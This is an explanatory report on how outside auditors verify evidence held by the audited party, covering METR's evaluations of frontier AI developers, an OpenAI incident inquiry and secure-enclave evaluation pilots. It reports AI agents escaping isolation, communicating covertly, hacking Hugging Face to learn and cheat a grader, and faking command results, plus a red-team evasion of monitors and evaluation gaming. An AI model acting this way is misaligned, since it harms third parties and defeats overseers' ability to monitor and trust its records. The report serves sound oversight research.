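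Several things let the researchers succeed where an AI auditor might not. First, they knew what should be in the data. The trial's protocol had named its outcome measures before the first patient enrolled, so they could see that the 2001 article emphasized other measures, on which paroxetine did better. After years of lawsuits and pressure from regulators, GSK had also posted its full internal report on the trial, which the researchers could compare with the data on the remote desktop. If GSK had removed a patient or changed a score, the data would have disagreed with the report.

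The material was also fixed, because the trial had ended in 1998 and regulators and lawyers had obtained documents from it long before the reanalysis began. An AI developer, by contrast, can alter a model from one day to the next. GSK also had less to protect by the time of the reanalysis. In 2012 it had pleaded guilty to US charges that included promoting paroxetine for patients under 18, and regulators had been warning about the drug's risks to young people since 2003. The company said the reanalysis was in line with what was already known about suicidal behaviour. Keller and his co-authors defended their original conclusions.

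GSK could slow the work but could not stop the team from publishing. It is hard to say how much the slow pace affected the findings, because nobody knows what the other 182 sets of forms would have added. The case still shows that an auditor can work on the host's machines and reach an unwelcome conclusion, provided that the material is fixed, outsiders hold enough of it to notice tampering, and the auditor is free to report.

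### How outsiders found out

The cases differ in which of the six guarantees failed, and in how far the host controlled the evidence that gave it away.

| Case | Guarantee that failed | What exposed the problem | Did the host control that evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek deficit | Completeness, faithful execution, later freedom to report | A new government, then Eurostat's inspections | Yes, until the election changed who was in charge |
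| Volkswagen | Secrecy of tests | Measurements on the road | No |
| Ad Library searches | Secrecy of tests | Internal documents obtained by Reuters | No |
| Social Science One | Completeness | Another Facebook publication | Yes, but it had not made the two agree |
| Meta election study | Currency; completeness is disputed | Congressional and press reports, then another Meta dataset | Partly |
| Study 329, as published in 2001 | Completeness | Documents released under legal pressure, then data on GSK's system | Partly |

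No outsider in these cases discovered the problem by putting more questions through the channel that was already giving the wrong answer. This is consistent with the proof that an outsider cannot detect a well-made manipulation from a single source under the host's control. The second source did not have to be perfect, or even wholly independent. Giglietto needed only a report that another part of Facebook had prepared for another purpose. Outside evaluators of frontier AI models often have much less to compare with.

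The pattern partly reflects how such cases become known, though. A host that controls every channel and keeps its different accounts consistent will not appear in this kind of table. The cases therefore show that independent channels caught the manipulation on record, but not that they catch most manipulation.

These cases also can't show how often hosts cheat or err, because nobody knows how many companies have altered evidence without leaving a trace, and the many that supplied accurate data seldom make the news. A case can show that a particular failure is possible for a real organisation with real staff and legal risks, and how someone noticed it. Volkswagen sold cars with the software in the United States for about six years before admitting it. If those cars had emitted only twice the limit on the road, the engineers who tested them in California might well have attributed the excess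 to hills and traffic.

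## What AI developers have shown outside evaluators

Anyone can test a commercial AI model through its public service, but only the developer can show an evaluator an unreleased model, an internal safety system or the records of an accident. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in California, does much of the outside testing of the most capable AI models (frontier models). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Three of them, produced without any company's involvement, cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. METR produced the other 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the terms of access it negotiated affected what it could find out.

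### Llama 4 and the best of 27

The best-known dispute over which model was tested arose on a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417, second on the leaderboard. Meta had earned that score with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. When LMArena later added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

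Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, so this resembled the option in the invented probe where the host offers a sibling model with a correct label. Many readers missed the label. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. LMArena also changed its rules and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this was a chat-optimised one that also did well on the Arena. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. The gap between second and 32nd place is on record, but any claim that Meta wanted people to confuse the two versions is a guess.

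*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported later that month that Meta, the laboratory mentioned earlier, had tested 27 private variants on the Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. LMArena allowed companies to test unreleased models without publishing the scores, so a company could test many and reveal only the one it liked. LMArena replied that every company was free to submit more models, and that one company's choice to run more tests did not make the system unfair to another.

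A company can inflate its score this way without reporting any false numbers. Suppose it submits five equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The measured scores are 1,291, 1,304, 1,297, 1,312 and 1,296. They average 1,300, but the company publishes the highest, 1,312. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of five such scores will be about 12 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

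Part of the winner's lead is usually genuine, because real variants differ in quality. If the true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 variants will measure about 45 points above the typical one. About 36 of those points reflect quality and 9 are luck. If a company releases the winner, its score is 9 points too high, and fresh votes will correct it. If the company releases a typical variant but quotes the winner's score, the claim is 45 points too high, and more votes on the winner will correct little of that. Correcting the rest requires testing the released model, as LMArena eventually did.

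The Arena therefore failed on identity in the case of Maverick, and private testing also weakened completeness. LMArena can partly fix both problems with little effort. It can require that the listed model be the released one, and it can publish how many variants each company tried so that readers can discount the score.

### Borrowing the companies' internal models

METR obtained much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop.

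Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning traces (also called chains of thought), the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Commercial products often show only a summary of this text. The companies also answered METR's questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

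The companies had no right to approve that public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they offered. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish. This time it published the unfavorable conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

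METR openly states what it conceded in return. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the public report, but a fifth could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing, though nothing suggests that one did. The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

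METR chose some of this restraint itself. To keep good working relationships, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader's comment below the summary is harsher: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The comment has some merit, although METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. It accepts access and free use of the models but no payment for its evaluations, and METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of around $71 million over about six months of 2026.

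METR had to rely mainly on each company's statement that it had supplied its best model, because no outsider has an inventory of a developer's checkpoints. The public service was a second source of evidence in earlier examples, but it is little help here because customers cannot use an internal model. An evaluator could compare the supplied model's performance with what the company says its staff achieve with AI, but that account also comes from the company.

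The raw reasoning raises a similar difficulty. METR concluded that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to work as a way of monitoring them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, including four benchmarks that METR ran to see how the models did without reasoning and experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. The companies supplied information about the models' architecture and stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR's conclusion depends partly on those statements, because if a company had trained a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning, the traces would be genuine and could still mislead METR.

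Through direct testing, METR established two points about Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents that a written description could not have. A METR staff member spent three weeks inside the company, with access to internal systems, trying to evade the monitoring software. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find the same feat very hard.

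The pilot dealt with the problem of findings going out of date better than most model evaluations do. METR assessed each company's use of AI over a stated month and planned to repeat the exercise, instead of testing one model when it went on sale. It warned that rogue deployments would probably become more robust within months. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

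### When the developer writes the case

Anthropic wrote the argument in its risk reports, and METR reviewed it. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the risk of sabotage by models in use in summer 2025. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy, and published the report with one internal review and one by METR.

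According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, so METR could check whether the public version left out anything important. METR also asked for assurances about which models the argument covered, and followed up in writing and in interviews with staff. One of its questions helped Anthropic discover an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it had taken many answers on good faith and that the process would not withstand a developer that set out to game it.

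A reviewer who reads the unredacted text can see what the company removed before publication, but not evidence that the company never put into the argument. METR had more control over the evidence in the Frontier Risk Report, where it chose the questions and ran its own tests. But a developer that writes its own case has to commit to a chain of reasoning, which a reviewer can check for weak steps.

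In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR drew partly on non-public information it had received for an earlier review. Repeated reviews may therefore make it harder for a company to disclose information selectively, since its new account has to be consistent with what the reviewer already knows.

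METR had been less critical in March of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. The currency problem also arose in that review, in this case with a document. METR had reviewed a draft dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and the public text was still going to change. METR (2026) expected the final text to match the March draft in content but not necessarily in wording, and promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) made the same promise in May. A hash of the draft would have revealed any edit, even a corrected comma, but someone still had to judge which edits mattered.

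### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their inquiry differs from the earlier evaluations because it examined a past event, so OpenAI could no longer give the investigators a better-behaved model to test. However, OpenAI still held nearly all the records.

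*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the three investigators' terms in detail. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. It also set the date range, explaining that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

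This scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, whether similar incidents had happened, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI had already disclosed at a security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the dates set for the independent inquiry excluded those events.

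OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's account ran to 37 pages and covered the period from before the attack to the days after it, while the outsiders' ran to 91 pages and covered a shorter period. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

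#### What OpenAI supplied

The first visit lasted two days. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of everything an agent did and wrote. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents that took part in the attack over those that found the message board but did not join the attack. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the datasets and, in their draft reports, pointed out the gaps. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, when it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the main message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the investigators had about 1,300 in total.

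The evaluators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they reduced to more than 70,000 messages and files, and they talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no fee and paid nothing for their use of OpenAI's models, which was worth about $400,000. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. Without that increase, they could hardly have analysed so much material in six days.

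The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not query an unreleased research model that OpenAI called HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of it. Without access, the investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions to test how readily it would do the same again. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has taken part in a break-in. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether OpenAI mainly wanted to protect research secrets. Both motives may have played a part.

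#### Checking the records against each other

To test whether their dataset was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity, since parts of many transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty, but it would almost certainly have exposed a large gap.

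OpenAI had supplied both sides of this comparison, so the check would not have caught a message missing from both. But agents read one another's messages and discussed them in their reasoning, so anyone who removed an episode would have had to remove traces of it from many transcripts. A little evidence also came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

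The investigators had far less evidence for the first part of the period. OpenAI said it had replaced the software repository the agents were using on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July.

Company-hosted audits usually raise doubts about the host, but here the investigators also had to consider whether the agents they were studying had tampered with the evidence. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained faked results from software commands. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July,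 after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had itself supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The copies made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

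The inquiry relied on both OpenAI's model and OpenAI's logs, so it would get a 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. That seems too harsh for work that cross-checked its records so carefully. Still, the investigators could have removed one of the two weaknesses by having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would have had to let those transcripts leave its control or bring the other model in-house.

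#### What the investigators concluded

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so that they could cheat on it. Many had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, but it did not prevent their publication.

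OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited these to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as such. OpenAI also removed some context about how HPIM was trained and used. A statement on the first page, which the investigators had negotiated in advance, says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore tell when something important is missing, provided that they trust the investigators' judgment of what is important.

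OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared the inquiry to an earlier investigation at OpenAI that the commenter regarded as a cover-up. Another found the limits surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more. The additional transcripts are hard to reconcile with a cover-up, though they are consistent with OpenAI wanting to avoid a damaging caveat in print.

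### The arrangements against the six guarantees

The table rates METR's three kinds of work on documented terms alone, without assuming anything about why a company set them.

| Guarantee | Frontier Risk Report | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Weak: each company identified its own best model | Weak: METR relied on assurances about the models covered | Mixed: many records, but no access to the main model |
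| Completeness | Mixed: METR set questions, but companies held the answers and could leave | Mixed: unredacted text, with evidence chosen by Anthropic | Good for 7–13 July, poor before that, none outside the agreed dates |
| Faithful execution | Good for METR's own tests | Weak for Anthropic's tests, which METR reviewed on paper | Mixed: investigators ran the analysis, using OpenAI's model |
| Secrecy of tests | Uncertain when a company hosts the model | Hardly applies to a written argument | Less important, since the events came before the questions |
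| Currency | Good: dated and repeated | Good: new review if the text changes materially | Good for a past event, but no guide to later models |
| Freedom to report | Fairly good: no approval of the text, but redaction and silent exit | Good in practice: METR published a negative verdict | Mixed: broad redaction rights, with important redactions flagged |

Outside evaluators have made more progress in gaining freedom to report their findings than in confirming which model they tested. METR negotiated its freedom to report clause by clause, and has published unwelcome findings as a result. Better contract terms would help less with confirming the model, because a company can promise in writing that it has supplied its best model, but METR still needs a way to check. Protected hardware, which has been tried in a pilot with Google's Gemini, could provide evidence about which model ran.

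The good ratings also depend on the companies having volunteered. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted more scrutiny than the law required, and a developer with more to hide would presumably have declined. METR's experience with these volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how the same terms would work with a reluctant company. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, discussed later, distinguish audits that assume the company is honest from those that do not.

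### Three dismissals

The Hugging Face inquiry depended on OpenAI employees to explain the records. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and later lost his job in a dispute over contact with METR. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, programme manager Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

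OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

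The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR.

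The two accounts of Korbak's case are partly compatible, since a company may ask an employee to talk to an auditor and still object to what he passes on or how. Without knowing what Korbak told METR, an outsider cannot say whether he broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI punished him for being candid. The dismissals, the accusation and the denial are documented, but the claims that OpenAI retaliated and that the three were careless with secrets are inferences.

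The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. It urged the company to keep its commitment to place third-party safety auditors inside the organisation. METR's next published work at OpenAI gives no sign of a complete break, though the work may have been done before the dismissals. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

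Even if OpenAI acted fairly, its employees may now be more guarded with auditors. Meta's researchers reportedly volunteered little during the 2020 election studies, and an employee who fears dismissal has more reason to answer only what the auditor asks. A written agreement on what the technical contact may disclose, with a copy for the auditor, would give that employee some protection and help the company show that someone had broken a rule.

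## Pilots that run audits inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. An audit inside one could give evaluators such as METR better evidence of what ran on a company's machines than the company's own account. Three trials since 2024 have tested the idea, progressing from a toy example to one of Google's Gemini models. The Gemini pilot did much to hide the auditors' questions from Google, but much less to show that the answers came from the model Google's customers use.

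### How an enclave limits its operator

An enclave is meant to provide the privacy and veracity that Trask and colleagues want from an operator. Privacy means that the operator cannot see the data, and veracity means that the agreed program actually runs on the data. Different mechanisms provide the two, and one can fail without the other failing.

An enclave keeps data private by encrypting it. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only encrypted data.

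Veracity depends on a signed statement from the chip, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The chip signs with a private key derived from unique secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the chip's secrets or the manufacturer's own keys leaked, the signature would no longer prove anything.

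A genuine signature is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the software does. An enclave could truthfully attest to a program that copies the auditor's questions to the developer, or to one that lets an administrator log in later and change the code. Trask and colleagues therefore add three safeguards:

- Measurement: as the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The signed report lists these hashes. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so data encrypted with that key can be read only inside this enclave.
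- Reproducible builds: a hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. If the source code is public and always produces an identical file, anyone can build the program and compare hashes. One person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swap.
- Verification before release: each party checks the signature and the hashes for itself. It also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It uploads its data only if everything matches.

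The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed source, so users have to trust the chip maker for those, as they already do for the signature. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version to target one of them.

With all this in place, a cloud operator would need the chip maker's help to cheat. An auditor who thinks such collusion is unlikely has good reason to rely on the enclave.

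### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run in an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. It used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's own models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests, so neither organisation risked a secret. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run large AI models. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation, so neither the model's owner nor the evaluator was vouching for the machine.

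Each side put a mock version of its asset on its own server. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks, and both organisations reviewed and signed it before the real files went into the enclave. The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation.

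Participants found the technical detail heavy, and some wanted an equivalent of the browser lock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. The evaluator could also see the model's whole internal design. This did no harm with GPT-2, but few companies would allow it with a commercial model. The test was useful practice, but it did not yet protect anything that either side wanted to hide.

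### A signed score for a named model

*Attestable Audits* focuses more on veracity. In its main procedure, the developer and the auditor each encrypt their files for an enclave, which runs the auditor's code on the developer's model. The enclave then publishes a signed record in a public log. The record contains the score and the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, so the developer cannot later attach the score to a different model.

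The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so they quantised the model to 4 bits. They also ran the quantised model without an enclave and an unquantised version on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
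|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining added cost came from running without a GPU. On these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expected a finished version on enclave-capable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

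Compressing a model raises the question of whether it is still the same model, since tests for swapped models treat a quantised version as altered. *Attestable Audits* addresses this by having an enclave compress the model and sign a record linking the hashes of the two versions. The record proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. In the prototype, general-knowledge accuracy was 7.5 points lower than on the GPU, though the context size also differed. The rate of toxic replies hardly differed, but each run produced only about a dozen of them, too few to reveal a modest change.

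The paper also considers repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. This strengthens veracity but weakens privacy, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the test questions.

### Secret questions for Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini pilot for Google DeepMind on 27 August. "Double-blind" means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The stated purpose was to prevent benchmark contamination, the leak of test questions into training data. An evaluator who uses a company's API hands over the questions in readable form. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but they don't rule out an accidental leak.

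OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

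AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A private prompt is no longer fully secret once a company's API has answered it, so the pilot used a reserve set that no model had processed. The reserve set's topics included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

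The machine was a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor that encrypts main memory and a single NVIDIA H100 with protections of its own. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and its evaluation code. They agree to work together.
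2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. For simple prompting, naming a standard interface is enough.
5. Each uploads its code and private files, with secret parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
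7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose in advance.

The blacked-out code in the fifth step could copy the prompts and send them away, so the designers let it call only functions from an approved list. A language model's secret design consists largely of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers, which public software libraries provide and which cannot send anything over a network. An automatic check can confirm that the hidden code uses nothing else. This keeps the prompts secret but does not show that the hidden code runs the right model.

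Google gave up considerably more control than the owner does in OpenMined's simpler scheme, where the owner runs the auditor's code and releases the answer. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and judged them. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, so it could not withhold an embarrassing answer before AVERI read it. Google kept the right to refuse the evaluation code.

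*Double Blind Evals* does not report how many prompts the evaluators used or how Gemini scored. AVERI and MLCommons each published a post about the pilot. The participants wrote the joint paper themselves, and 15 of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

### Google as auditee, landlord and witness

The case for trusting an enclave depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker having too little reason to collude against the user. Microsoft had no interest in how GPT-2 answered in the 2024 test, but in 2026 the cloud operator was also the company being tested, so it had a stake in the results.

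| Role | 2024 test | Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Chip makers | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Attestation check | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Secrets at stake | None | Weights and prompts |

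In a complete version of the design, Google would have needed help from Intel and NVIDIA to cheat, and they had no obvious motive to provide it. But Trask and colleagues disclose three shortcomings in the pilot that gave Google possible ways to cheat on its own.

The most direct problem is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report on which the evaluators relied, so Google could in principle have vouched for a machine it had altered. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had pointed out after the 2024 test that an outside service could do this instead, and that anyone can run one, provided the parties trust the operator.

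The operating system inside the enclave could not be verified as fully as the design requires. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce one exactly. An evaluator could confirm that the enclave ran the version Google had published, but had to trust Google and the outside validators that this version came from the published code.

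The gap in code inspection seems the most serious. Gemini runs on Google's proprietary software, and replacing all of it with open-source functions would have required more engineering than the project could take on. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the approved list could not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Encrypted memory does not protect against uninspected code that runs inside the enclave, because that code handles the prompts in readable form. The model server communicated through a channel that connects programs on the same machine, which by itself offers no route to the outside, but an evaluator cannot rule out that another route existed without reading the rest of the code.

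Nothing in the record suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The pilot probably prevented the most common kind of leak, in which test questions sit in an ordinary log that someone later adds to a training set. To get the prompts, someone at Google would have had to act deliberately, by hiding a route in the model server or falsifying an attestation. This is much better than a contract for an evaluator worried about accidents, but the secrecy of the questions still depended partly on the developer's honesty, which matters if the evaluator suspects the developer of cheating. Isaac and colleagues omit these qualifications when they state in the announcement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

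Renting the machine from a company that is not under audit would remove much of the difficulty. Google already has this more neutral role in medicine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that hospitals can use Google's enclaves to test medical AI on patient records without exposing either the records or the model's code. To have Gemini audited this way, Google would have to place the model's weights in another company's data centre, with the enclave as their main protection. A public body could also be the host. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has announced a programme in which developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in an isolated environment that the agency provides. This restores something like the neutral custodian, but only for developers willing to submit a model.

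A host that physically possesses the hardware is harder to defend against than one that can reach it only over a network, regardless of who rents out the machine.

### Which model was in the enclave?

An enclave can show that the auditor's program ran as written without showing that the host loaded the deployed checkpoint. In the invented probe from earlier, the deployed checkpoint gave 120 harmful answers to 1,000 requests and its cautious sibling gave 20. Suppose the host loads the sibling into a perfect enclave, with every line of code open to inspection. The attestation is valid and the auditor's program runs as written, but the result is 20 instead of 120.

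The enclave would still have prevented the host from editing the count, refusing the 200 most damaging requests, or adjusting a filter to block exactly the requests in the test, because the host would not have known what those requests were. The host would have had to choose a model before the run and accept the results. This protection helps most when the auditor's questions are hard to predict.

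In the Gemini pilot, the measurements that Trask and colleagues describe cover the software, from the firmware to the application. Google uploaded the weights privately afterwards, and the paper mentions no published hash that would tie them to a particular release. *Attestable Audits* records such a hash. Even with one, an outsider could not match the audited weights to the public Gemini service, because Google does not tell customers which weights file the service runs. AVERI therefore depended on Google to load the right model, much as METR depended on four companies to identify their best models.

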